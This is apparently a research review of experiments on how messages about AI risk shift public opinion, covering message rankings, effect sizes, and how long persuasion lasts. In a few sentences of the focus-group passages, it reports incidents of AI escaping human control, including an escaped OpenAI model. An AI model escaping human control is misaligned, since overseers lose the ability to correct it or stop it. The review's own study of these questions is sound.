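Nobody appears to have published a test that separates the effect of a message about misuse from that of a message about loss of control. Johanna's articles covered both dangers. Ward and colleagues used a story about chemical weapons, but they were comparing describing victims with citing statistics.

One difficulty is that "loss of control" covers very different claims. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes several survey statements on the subject, among them that people may rely too much on AI for important decisions and that humans may be unable to control the harms that future systems cause. Someone could easily accept the first and reject the second, so averaging the answers may hide what a warning changed.

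Another gap is the effect of messages about rivalry with China. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly assigned Americans to read messages about an AI arms race, but that was years before ChatGPT, and the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. No newer randomized test of the same message on the public appears to have been published, although politicians use it often. Such a test could matter a good deal to supporters of regulation, since "China will get there first" is the obvious reply to a call for a pause.

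### The results together

The effects below are differences from the control group unless the table gives another comparison. The control group in Bursztyn and colleagues' study read only about AI's benefits.

| Frame | Experiment | Outcome | Effect | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction and loss of control | Hoes and Gilardi, 2024 | Belief that AI can cause existential harms | +0.25 to +0.28 on a 5-point scale | None reported |
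| | | Concern about immediate harms | Inconsistent | None reported |
| Catastrophe, frightening article | Johanna | Existential risk is "extremely high" | 9%, against 2% | None reported |
| | | Support for regulation and for a pause | Higher | None reported |
| Job loss | Battiston and colleagues, 2024 | Politicians should intervene | +6.7 points | No difference after two months |
| | | Willing to sign a petition | No significant change | Not reported |
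| Several present harms | US mock news articles, 2024 | Expected effects of AI | −0.80 on a 7-point scale | None reported |
| | | Importance of federal regulation | +0.21 on a 7-point scale | None reported |
| Energy use | Brodeur and colleagues, 2025 | AI's effect on the environment | −29 on a scale from −100 to 100 | None reported |
| | | Support for regulation | +5.4 on a scale from −100 to 100 | None reported |
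| | | Preference for ordinary appliances | No significant change | None reported |
| Harm to learning | Bursztyn and colleagues, 2026 | Belief about AI and thinking skills | 0.43 SD more negative | None reported |
| | | Prefer that no student use AI | +13 points | None reported |
| | | Price parents would pay for AI | No change | None reported |
| Several harms compared | Social Change Lab, 2026 | Willingness to act (index) | Environment 100, jobs 58, extinction 14 | None reported |

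The effects on policy views are small to moderate. They are about 0.12 SD for the mock news article, 0.19 SD for the job-loss statement and 0.33 SD for the parents' preference for a ban. Brodeur and colleagues' effect on views about regulation is roughly 0.11 SD, if their five groups were of equal size. Three of the four effects are between one and two times Coppock's rule of thumb of 0.1 SD. The effect was larger for the parents, who read about a danger to their own children.

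The gap between opinion and behaviour also appears outside AI. In *Real, but Limited* (2022), Amsalem and Zoizner pooled 138 framing experiments on political subjects and found medium-sized effects on attitudes but negligible effects on behaviour. The AI experiments fit that pattern well enough that campaigners should expect it, and should be suspicious of any account of a test that presents a rise in concern as a rise in activism.

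### Whether results from 2024 still apply

Much of this evidence dates from 2024, and public opinion has changed since then. By early 2026, 57% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast and only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly, according to Blue Rose Research. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, which found strong support for regulating AI in all of them. When shown pairs of hypothetical proposals, respondents chose those that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first.

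When most people already agree with a message, there are fewer left to persuade. If opinions follow a bell curve, a warning that shifts everyone by 0.2 SD raises support from 50% to 58%, but from 80% only to 85%. The warning is equally persuasive in both cases. A campaigner who repeats a 2024 test today and gets a smaller percentage-point effect should therefore check support in the control group before concluding that the message is weaker.

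In Battiston and colleagues' 2024 experiment, the job-loss statement raised concern about jobs mostly among people who had started out optimistic. There may also be fewer optimists now, though how many depends heavily on the question asked. Blue Rose Research reports that 44% of Americans were optimistic about the future development of AI, but only 18% about its long-term impact on society.

Other changes could make warnings work better. Writers can now point to real incidents of AI escaping human control, which a 2024 article had to ask readers to imagine. The most compelling script in the Engagious focus groups, which had no random assignment, put the escaped OpenAI model between current problems and future catastrophe. Not every worry about AI has grown. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites surveys by the Seismic Foundation in which concern about losing control of AI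 fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

There is more room to change how highly people rank AI among other issues. Blue Rose Research found in January 2026 that Americans ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues, even though it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. The experiments in the table mostly measured what people believe about AI or want done about it, and a message could change both without raising AI's rank.

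The direction of the 2024 results probably still holds, since the newer experiments on energy and education also changed beliefs more easily than behaviour. The exact effect sizes are a poor guide to what the same texts would do today. Hoes and Gilardi have published their headlines, data and code, so anyone who can fund a survey could repeat the test.

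## What message rankings show and what they leave out

Comparing many messages in a randomized test takes many participants, because each message needs its own group of readers. If researchers divided 1,000 people among 18 messages and a control group, each group would have about 53 people, and the test could reliably detect only effects larger than half an SD. The AI messages in the experiments above moved policy views by at most about a third of an SD. Researchers can use fewer participants if they show each person many of the messages and ask which ones they prefer.

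*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports the main message ranking for AI. Researchers from the Seismic Foundation (a group that campaigns on AI safety), the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

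### How MaxDiff works

They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It has four steps:

1. A computer picks four of the 18 messages at random and shows them together.
2. The participant picks the most compelling and the least compelling of the four. In this test, the researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.
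3. The participant does the same with new sets of four, 15 times in all.
4. The researchers count how often people picked each message as best and as worst.

Each person therefore saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages, counting repeats, or each of the 18 messages about 3.3 times on average. Choosing the best and worst messages in a question takes two clicks and settles five of the six possible comparisons among the four, because the best beats the other three and the worst also loses to the two in between.

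The simplest score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times picked as best} - \text{times picked as worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

Across all participants, each message appeared about 3,540 times. If people picked a message as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times, its score would be (1,200 − 600) / 3,540, or about 0.17. A score of zero means people picked the message as best and as worst equally often.

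Rankings have a major advantage over ratings because participants can't give every message the highest score. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated the impact of a catastrophe for humanity about the same as that of misinformation, and a forced choice would have made them put one above the other.

### Jobs and children first, extinction last

| Theme | Result | Who responded most |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score | People aged 65 and over with adult children |
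| Children | Also high, with the least variation between its three messages | The same group, and women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Middling | Trump voters and the oldest participants |
| Inequality | More often worst than best | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often worst than best | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score | People aged 18 to 24, who placed it fourth of six |

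*From Catastrophic to Concrete* calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics" in its summary, but its detailed results contradict this. The theme came last or second to last in most groups, though not among the youngest adults. That exception may be due to chance, which can move a score by about 0.14 either way in a group of 100 people. In the full sample, chance can move a score by only about 0.04, so a different sample of a thousand Americans would probably have produced much the same ranking.

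Each theme was tested with only three sentences, and different ones might have changed the ranking. In the mental health theme, a single sentence made a large difference. People disliked "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" so much that it lowered the whole theme's average. The other two messages averaged zero, which would have put mental health in the middle of the ranking. The researchers conclude that theme matters more than style, and that seems right for jobs and children. But a better sentence about extinction might also have moved that theme up at least a place or two.

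### One ranking, many possible effects

Every MaxDiff question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores average about zero. Some of the 18 messages would score below zero whether all of them were brilliant or all were useless. The low score for extinction means that people preferred the other messages, but it doesn't mean that the extinction messages put anyone off.

The invented figures below show the problem. Each is the share of people who signed a petition after reading one message, minus the share who signed without reading any.

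| | Jobs | Children | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three messages work | +12 points | +11 | +10 |
| The messages barely work | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| All three messages backfire | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Participants who knew exactly how each message would affect them would give the same ranking in all three cases, even though a campaign should use the extinction message in the first case and drop it in the third. The size of the gap between two scores doesn't distinguish the cases either. In the first case, if everyone noticed the small differences, they would all pick jobs as best and extinction as worst, and the two scores would be as far apart as possible.

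The 2025 test had no control group that read nothing, and a ranking doesn't measure whether people change their views of AI or sign a petition. Participants also saw the messages side by side, whereas someone reading a warning about extinction in a newspaper isn't comparing it with one about children.

### How well people predict persuasion

Message rankings assume that people know what would persuade them. A participant who picks the message most likely to make them act is making a prediction, and research suggests that people are poor at predicting what persuades.

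Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, compared forecasts by political professionals and laypeople for 172 campaign messages on 21 issues. The professionals did no better than the laypeople, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that 65% of the professionals had worked in politics for more than a decade and 91% had helped to develop political messages. Their one advantage was that, unlike the laypeople, they did not tend to overestimate how persuadable the public is.

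It may be hard to predict which messages will persuade best partly because the differences between them are small. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed 617 advertisements that 51 campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. They used the testing platform's complete archive, so their sample did not leave out disappointing results. The advertisements' effects differed by small but meaningful amounts, and common theories of what makes an advertisement persuasive were poor predictors of which ones would work best.

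Those forecasts were about other people, but a field trial on climate events suggests that people also misjudge what will motivate them personally. For *Tell don't ask* (2026), Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion to show advertisements to more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Advertisements that urged people to take part worked better than those that politely invited them. According to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026), the message that people said would motivate them was not the one that worked.

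But the trial compared two ways of asking for the same thing, and people may find it easier to judge between subjects as different as jobs and extinction. Extinction also came last in Social Change Lab's randomized trial in Britain, which gives this some support. The bottom of the 2025 ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the order of the themes above it.

### Three explanations that the test did not examine

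*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological reasons why extinction messages do badly.

The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality cause anxiety, which people counter by playing down or rejecting whatever reminded them. If so, people would notice a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book on superintelligence, but dismiss it at once.

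People also tend to underestimate anything that grows by a constant multiple, which is called exponential growth bias. Something that doubles every six months grows about 1,000-fold in five years (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Someone who expects every six-month period to add the same amount as the first will predict only 11-fold growth. A forecast in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems will sound absurd to that person.

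The third is the self-reference effect, which is people's tendency to remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. People can relate messages about jobs or childhood to their own experience more easily than messages about an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through.

The MaxDiff test varied the theme and style of the messages, but not how much they reminded people of death or how well people understood growth. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Personal relevance comes closest to being tested, because the themes differ in how near they are to daily life, but they also differ in many other ways.

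Some of the results fit the explanations poorly. Weapons of mass destruction are a fairly vivid reminder of death, yet messages about them beat those on inequality and mental health. The children theme also did very well, even though participants in the researchers' focus groups associated it with teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. A defender of the theory could reply that those were other people's deaths. Messages about jobs appealed most to people aged 65 and over, most of whom no longer work, and people without children ranked the children theme second.

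Blue Rose Research found a similar pattern in March 2026. Of the Americans it surveyed, 79% were concerned that young people would find fewer jobs because of AI, but only 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to it within a year. So "personal relevance" has to include worry about other people, which makes it a weaker explanation.

There is also evidence that people don't simply dismiss extinction warnings. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines made ordinary participants more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people before and after a Harvard event about the book whose title supposedly makes people defensive. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, though these respondents are a poor guide to the public.

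### Why some Americans rejected the 2023 statement

Researchers can also simply ask people why they resist an extinction message. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* did this in 2023 for the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans had agreed with the statement and 26% had disagreed. For this study, the researchers recruited 1,101 new participants online and sorted the written explanations of the 342 who disagreed, each of which could contain several reasons.

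| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not intelligent, conscious or independent enough to do harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection is that other risks should take priority over AI. The statement's wording prompts this objection by placing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people answered that AI was, as one put it, "not nuclear war bad", and others named climate change. People below the median age of 30 gave this kind of answer more often than older people (43% to 28%). Someone who objects only to the comparison may still want strict rules for AI, so disagreement with the statement is a poor measure of opposition to regulation.

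These answers only partly support the psychological explanations. We would expect "not yet" from people who underestimate how fast AI improves, but also from people who had used the chatbots and voice assistants of 2023. One participant pointed out that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. Few people would write that they rejected a statement because it made them think of death, even if that were the reason. Rethink Priorities warns that stated reasons may be rationalisations, and that someone whose objection has been answered may find another.

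The 59% agreement rate also helps interpret the MaxDiff result, because a majority can accept a warning about extinction while finding almost any other warning about AI more compelling.

### Other rankings agree more about the bottom than the top

No 2026 test appears to have repeated the six-theme ranking. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, but the finding came from the Seismic Foundation, so it isn't independent confirmation.

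The results of Social Change Lab's independent British trial match the American test's on extinction but not at the top of the ranking. Environmental harm came far ahead of job loss in the British trial, but the American test had no environmental message, so it could not have shown this. It also had no theme on relationships in general, yet *From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends "Children & Relationships" as a single theme. In the British trial, harm to relationships came well below job loss. The ranking gives good support to the advice to talk about children, but the advice to talk about relationships is based on polls in which 60% of people said they were concerned.

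Polls of concern can rank AI worries quite differently from the MaxDiff test. In October 2025, the same month as that test, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes tools for better reasoning, asked 403 people to rate 16 worries about AI. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came top, well ahead of the rest, which were close together. None of those three was among the six MaxDiff themes. The wording of a poll question can also affect the answers. In the Blue Rose Research survey, 56% of people were concerned about someone in their family losing a job because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about a job loss for any reason. The second group ought to include everyone in the first, so mentioning AI evidently added some worry.

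Two tests from 2026 suggest that how a message is built may matter as much as its theme. *UK Compass* describes a survey in which 2,774 British adults rated the persuasiveness of five messages on AI policy moment by moment (a dial test). The strongest messages named who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what to do about it. A message about extinction could include all four, but the 2023 statement includes only the stakes.

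The Engagious focus groups of July and August 2026 are more direct evidence against the idea that catastrophe is a hopeless subject. Most participants had not heard about the escaped OpenAI model, and many were horrified. The script included an admission that the story resembled science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. The incident is a good answer to people who say that AI is not a threat yet or will always obey humans. But the script covered jobs, data centres and harm to children before catastrophe, so its starting point is consistent with the 2025 ranking.

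### Raising an issue's importance

Supporters of the 2025 ranking can reasonably reply to much of this criticism that they mainly want to make AI a higher priority for voters, rather than change opinions. Most people already want AI regulated, but they don't feel strongly that it matters more than the cost of living, and a legislator can safely ignore a view that voters hold but never think about. A message about children could make AI more important to voters without changing their estimate of the danger, by connecting it to something they already care about.

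Search data offer some support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement and the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November. They rose in August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. This is suggestive, but a campaigner's sentence about children may not have the same effect as news of a death and a lawsuit. The researchers also call search data a limited measure of importance.

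The MaxDiff test compared messages about AI only with one another, so a message could win easily and still leave AI in 29th place among the issues that Americans care about. The researchers' focus groups give a reason to worry about the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to those jobs as a political question, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

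It is also unclear whether concern about children would lead to rules on the most dangerous systems. The researchers hope it would, since safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability could protect a teenager from a chatbot and also reduce the risk of catastrophe. But they admit that lawmakers might stop at age limits and parental controls. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell and grew into a broad system of regulation, and California's much narrower law on companion chatbots. A few examples can't show which outcome is more likely.

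The Engagious groups offer one hint that the gap may be smaller than it looks. Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants supported all six policies put to them, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch". If that holds in a proper sample, a campaign for such rules could begin with the harms people already care about, without having to convince everyone that AI might end humanity.

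## Which effects last

In most experiments on AI messages, participants answered questions within minutes of reading. A writer usually needs the change to survive longer, at least until a hearing or an election. Persistence is the share of an immediate effect that remains at a later survey:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{readers' average} - \text{control group's average, at the later survey}}{\text{readers' average} - \text{control group's average, right after reading}}$$

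Op-eds have kept about half of their effect after a month, and conversations with a persuasive AI have kept about 15% of theirs for most of a year. If an article raised support for an AI law from 50% to 60%, keeping half of that effect would leave support at 55%, and keeping 15% would leave it at 51.5%.

| | Right after reading | 50% persistence | 15% persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 10 points | 10 × 0.50 = 5 points | 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 points |
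| Extra supporters per 1,000 readers | 100 | 50 | 15 |
| People needed in each group to detect the effect four times out of five | about 400 | about 1,600 | about 17,000 |

A good deal of the confusion about whether effects last comes from follow-up surveys, which usually have fewer people than the original and are looking for a smaller effect. They often find nothing significant even when some effect remains. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* cites an experiment by Druckman and Nelson in which a message raised support for a bill by 0.71 points on a 7-point scale, and by 0.41 points ten days later. Only about half of the participants came back, and the later figure was not significantly different from either zero or 0.71. Reporting that result as 58% persistence, or as an effect that disappeared, would not be very informative.

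The ratio is also unreliable when the immediate effect is small. The effect of the Fox News article on marijuana laws was 0.13 SD at first and 0.21 SD two weeks later, a persistence of about 160%. But the first estimate was imprecise, and participants had chosen another article to read between the two measurements, so this is poor evidence that the effect grew.

Persistence also describes the group's average, not individual readers. If half of the readers change their minds before the first survey and change back before the second, while the other half change theirs only between the surveys, the average effect is the same both times. Persistence is then 100%, even though no reader's change lasted from the first survey to the second.

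### People who don't come back

Attrition, the loss of participants between surveys, can make an article's effect seem to last after it has disappeared. Suppose a study has 1,000 readers and 1,000 people in a control group, and by the follow-up, 500 people in each group support the law the article argued for. But 100 opponents who found the article irritating skip the second survey, while the control group loses 50 supporters and 50 opponents. Support is now 500/900, or 56%, among the remaining readers, and 450/900, or 50%, in the control group. Both groups lost 10% of their members, so comparing return rates would not reveal the problem.

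A simpler mistake is to divide the later effect among people who returned for the follow-up survey by the immediate effect among all participants. People who return may be more attentive and may have changed their opinions more at first, which would make the effect look more durable than it was. Researchers can avoid this by calculating both effects using only the people who returned.

Coppock and colleagues compared dropout across groups in their op-ed experiment. Of the 3,571 online workers, 84% answered again after 10 days and 69% after 30. The share missing at 10 days ranged from 13% of those who had read about veterans to 18% of those who had read about Amtrak. Chance would produce a spread that large about one time in ten. By day 30, the differences between groups were even more consistent with chance. The researchers still had to assume that the people who came back would have done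 so whichever op-ed they had read. That is plausible for a survey that paid $1, but no test of return rates can prove it.

### Op-eds after 10 and 30 days

The op-eds retained 52.1% of their immediate effect after 10 days and 50.0% after 30 days, each with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. The average effect fell from 0.52 standard deviations to roughly 0.27 and then 0.26. The pattern was much the same for all five topics, though not every op-ed's later effect was statistically significant on its own.

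Coppock and colleagues were surprised that the decline didn't continue. If the effect had lost the same amount in each ten-day period, almost nothing would have remained by day 20. If it had halved every ten days, 12.5% would have remained by day 30. They call the actual pattern a "hockey stick", because it drops steeply and then runs nearly flat.

Their explanation is that an op-ed both primes and informs its readers. The priming wears off within days, but readers keep the information. On this account, roughly half of the immediate shift was priming, and the other half was learning that lasted at least a month.

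This is a sensible reading of the results, but the experiment did not measure priming and learning separately, and other processes could produce the same curve. Participants' wish to please the researchers may have faded, or forgetting alone could explain the curve, since people tend to forget new material quickly at first and more slowly afterwards. In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock offers a slightly different account that needs no separate priming effect, in which readers give a new argument too much weight at first, then give it less but still take it into account.

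Participants might also have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. The distraction task in the 10-day survey made a negligible difference, which counts against simple recall. But everyone had answered the questions immediately after reading, and saying that they favoured a flat tax may have led some people to think of themselves as favouring one. Researchers could test this by adding a group that reads the op-ed but first answers the questions ten days later.

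A control group that read a neutral article on the same subject would test the researchers' explanation more directly. If priming caused half of the original effect, the immediate effect compared with this group should be about half as large and should hardly fade.

### Does information last longer?

The broadest evidence comes from *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, which compares 18 experiments, including the op-ed study, that followed up with participants after about 10 days. On average, 44% of the immediate effect remained (standard error 2 points), but this share varied widely. Research evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime kept 93% of its effect, while asking about gun control in terms of safety or rights had a strong effect at first and none at the follow-up. Larger immediate effects did not last better than smaller ones.

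Coppock ranked the experiments by how long he expected their effects to last, from those that gave people information (longest) to those that reminded people of things they already knew (shortest).

| Predicted persistence | Number of experiments | Share of effect remaining after about 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5 | 58% |
| Moderate | 7 | 34% |
| Weak | 6 | 18% |

The pattern fits the theory well, but it depends heavily on one judgement. In one of the "weak" experiments, people learned what economists agreed on about several policies, and only 15% of the effect remained. Coppock acknowledges that this message gave people information, but he classed it as weak because it more or less told them the correct answer. Someone else could easily have put it with the other information. Using the published estimates and standard errors, moving that one experiment would lower the "strong" average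 to about 46% and raise the "weak" one to about 37%, leaving a gap of 9 points instead of 40. (The "weak" prediction for the economists was registered in advance, so he did not choose it to fit the result. None of the five "strong" predictions was.)

The economists' result suggests a risk for campaigns built around expert agreement, because people may readily accept an expert's conclusion without the reasons for it and then forget it. This is not a general rule, though. In a separate experiment on the scientific consensus about climate change, 40% of the effect on people's beliefs about that consensus remained after 26 days.

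### Conversations after one month and ten months

Newer studies of persuasion by AI follow people for longer than the op-ed experiment did. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained a month later.

Those percentages describe conversations, but an op-ed is more like the 200-word messages that some participants read instead. The messages immediately moved people about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation. Opinions changed by reading may fade faster than those changed by talking, because a conversation lets people raise their own objections and hear an answer.

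*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. Participants in Britain had text conversations about policy, typically lasting 14 minutes, with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included ordinary people, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated the same policies again.

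| Persuader | Immediate effect | Effect 5 to 10 months later (95% confidence interval) | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

The researchers calculated both columns of effects from the same conversations, which avoids comparing all participants with only those who returned. About 69% of the original participants came back, the same share that returned after only 30 days in the op-ed experiment. Return rates did not differ between the AI and human groups, and the AI's lead remained when the researchers checked for uneven attrition. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up.

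The gap between 14% persistence for the AI and 5% for the humans is weak evidence that the AI's effect lasts better. Dividing the confidence intervals for the remaining effects by the immediate effects gives a persistence of roughly 3% to 26% for the AI and −15% to 26% for the humans. If the humans' effect had also persisted at 14%, it would have been 1 point, well inside their confidence interval. The AI's remaining effect may have been larger only because its immediate effect was larger. Hackenburg and colleagues say only that the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did.

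These results also make it less likely that information, once learned, stays for good. The AI conversations averaged about 37 checkable factual claims each, yet most of their effect had faded by the follow-up. The flat part of the op-ed curve may have been a slow decline. An effect that was 52% on day 10 and fell at a steady rate to 14% by the tenth month would have been about 48% on day 30. The estimate in the op-ed experiment was 50%, with a standard error of 2.4 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish such a decline from a plateau. Op-eds and conversations may fade at different speeds, and no published study appears to have followed op-ed readers for ten months.

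Effects on behaviour lasted no better than effects on opinion. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people who had talked to an AI gave much more of a £1 bonus to charity than people who had talked to professional fundraisers. When the researchers gave them another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

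How much this fading matters depends on when the author needs the effect. Half of an op-ed's effect remains for a vote a month after publication. A campaign aimed at an election ten months away should probably assume that most of any single article's effect will be gone by then, and publish later or more often.

### When another message follows

Follow-up surveys like these can't show whether an effect faded because people forgot the message or because they read a rebuttal, since nobody controls what participants read between surveys. *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022), by Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, describes an experiment designed to separate the two. It ran over four surveys, and 2,898 Americans completed the last one. Participants first read an accurate science article on climate change. According to MPR News' *Factual climate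 change reporting can influence Americans positively, but not for long* (2022), the texts in the second and third surveys included another science article, an opinion article sceptical of climate science, and an article about the partisan debate over climate change.

The first article made beliefs more accurate and increased support for government action, including among Republicans. Both effects faded with time. Reading the sceptical opinion article could weaken them further, but reading the article about partisan conflict didn't.

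The rival message was itself an opinion article, so a single op-ed may not be enough to change opinion for long, and a reply to one may be worth writing. If a newspaper prints a warning about AI one week and a column calling the danger hype the next, the warning's effect will probably fade faster than the 2018 experiment suggests.

Some of the most durable effects may have lasted because nobody answered the original message. In an experiment by Tewksbury and colleagues that Coppock reviews, people who read news stories for or against regulating hog farms differed in opinion by 24.1 percentage points at first and 25.2 points three weeks later. Most of them probably heard nothing more about hog farms. By contrast, news that presented the enlargement of the European Union as a political game made people more cynical by 0.44 points on a 5-point scale, but the effect was only 0.02 points a week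 later. AI is now in the news far more than hog farms are, so people who read a message about AI are likely to encounter competing ones.

Repeating a message can slow the fading of its effect. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports an experiment in which 2,588 people received either one message on climate change or three, spaced two days or a week apart. A week after treatment, 32% of the effect of a single message remained, compared with 83% of the effect of three. The extra messages prolonged the effect but did not raise it above the peak effect of one message. Even this advantage was short-lived, hence the words "But Only In the Short Term" in the paper's full title.

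The cumulative effect of a steady supply of articles is much harder to test. The researchers who ran the marijuana experiment also tried to measure the effect of reading two articles from the same outlet. They calculated that a proper test with their Fox News article would take 12,000 to 36,000 people, depending on the number of groups, even if the second article had as large an effect as the first.

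A message can also prepare readers for counterarguments. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, people read a warning about misleading claims on climate science, then saw such a claim immediately, about 10 days later or about 30 days later. Some read the warning again on day 10 as a booster. Across the research as a whole, boosters that strengthened people's memory of the warning made their resistance last longer. The same design would suit op-eds on AI, because the likely objections (that the danger is science fiction, or that China will get there first) are easy to predict and answer in advance. Varying the delay before the objection would show how long the preparation lasts.

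### Almost no follow-ups on AI warnings

Battiston and colleagues' experiment on job losses appears to be the only randomized test of an AI risk message with a published follow-up. After two months, it found no remaining differences in policy preferences. This makes a large lasting effect unlikely, but the follow-up was too small to distinguish an effect that had halved from one that had disappeared. If its 2,991 participants were spread evenly over the four groups, each group had about 750 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 7 points. The message had originally raised support for political intervention by 6.7 points. If half of that rise had lasted, as half of the effect did with op-eds, the difference would have been about 3.4 points, and a simple comparison of two groups that size would have missed it roughly seven times in ten.

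Hoes and Gilardi report no later survey for their extinction headlines, and neither do the other AI experiments on energy, education and general risk. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, researchers included a packet of alarming "Doomsday" articles to check whether one reading session could shift opinions at all, which is a different question from whether the shift would last. (Interviewers have asked AI researchers months later whether a conversation about risk had a lasting effect on them, but without a randomly chosen comparison group.)

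*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed attendees before and after the Harvard book talk, but it also lacks a later follow-up. Among attendees with little prior knowledge of the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. If the effects of new information last, the newcomers' shift should be fairly durable, because they had the most to learn. But they had also heard the fewest counterarguments, so a sceptical talk might move them just as easily. A third survey a month later would have given some idea which prediction was right, even without a control group.

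Until someone runs such follow-ups, any estimate of how long the effects of AI warnings last has to come from research on other subjects. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines produced a shift of about a quarter of a point on a 5-point scale. At 50% persistence, about 0.13 points would remain, and at 15%, about 0.04, which is too little for most surveys to detect. These are guesses, and they could be too high if people see AI warnings as speculative and soon dismiss them, or too low if later news keeps reminding people of what they read.

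News could also make a warning's effect appear to fade even if its readers still believe it. Persistence depends on the difference between readers and the control group, who also see the news. Suppose a warning raises the share of people who think AI could escape human control from 40% to 50%, and a month later a widely reported incident raises the control group's share to 50% as well. If the readers are still at 50%, the measured effect and its persistence are both zero, although every reader who was persuaded still believes the warning. Follow-ups to AI experiments should therefore report each group's average at each survey, as well as the difference between the groups.

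## Whether elites respond differently from the public

Coppock and colleagues ran their op-ed experiment twice, once on online workers, representing the public, and once on people who work in or near politics. For the second version, they compiled 32,498 email addresses of journalists and editors, think tank scholars and law professors, lobbyists, congressional staff, state legislators and their staff, and Wall Street bankers, traders and analysts. After an advance notice, an invitation and two reminders, 2,181 people completed the survey, or about one in fifteen, and 1,358 of them answered again 10 days later. The researchers paid none of them, because many officials may not accept gifts. The texts and questions were the same as in the public version, except that the researchers left out the climate op-ed because they expected too few replies to fill six groups.

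### About half the effect, on average

| Op-ed | Main question, public (scale points) | Main question, elites (scale points) | Composite, public (SDs) | Composite, elites (SDs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amtrak | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Flat tax | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Veterans | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Wall Street | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

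On the composite scales, elites moved an average of 0.28 SD and the public 0.58, both measured in SDs of the online workers' control group. (The public's average over all five op-eds was 0.52, but this comparison excludes the climate op-ed, which had the weakest effect.) Using the same SD for both groups could mislead if elites' opinions were much more spread out than the public's, but the standard errors imply that they were not. Dividing by the elites' own SDs gives an average of 0.29.

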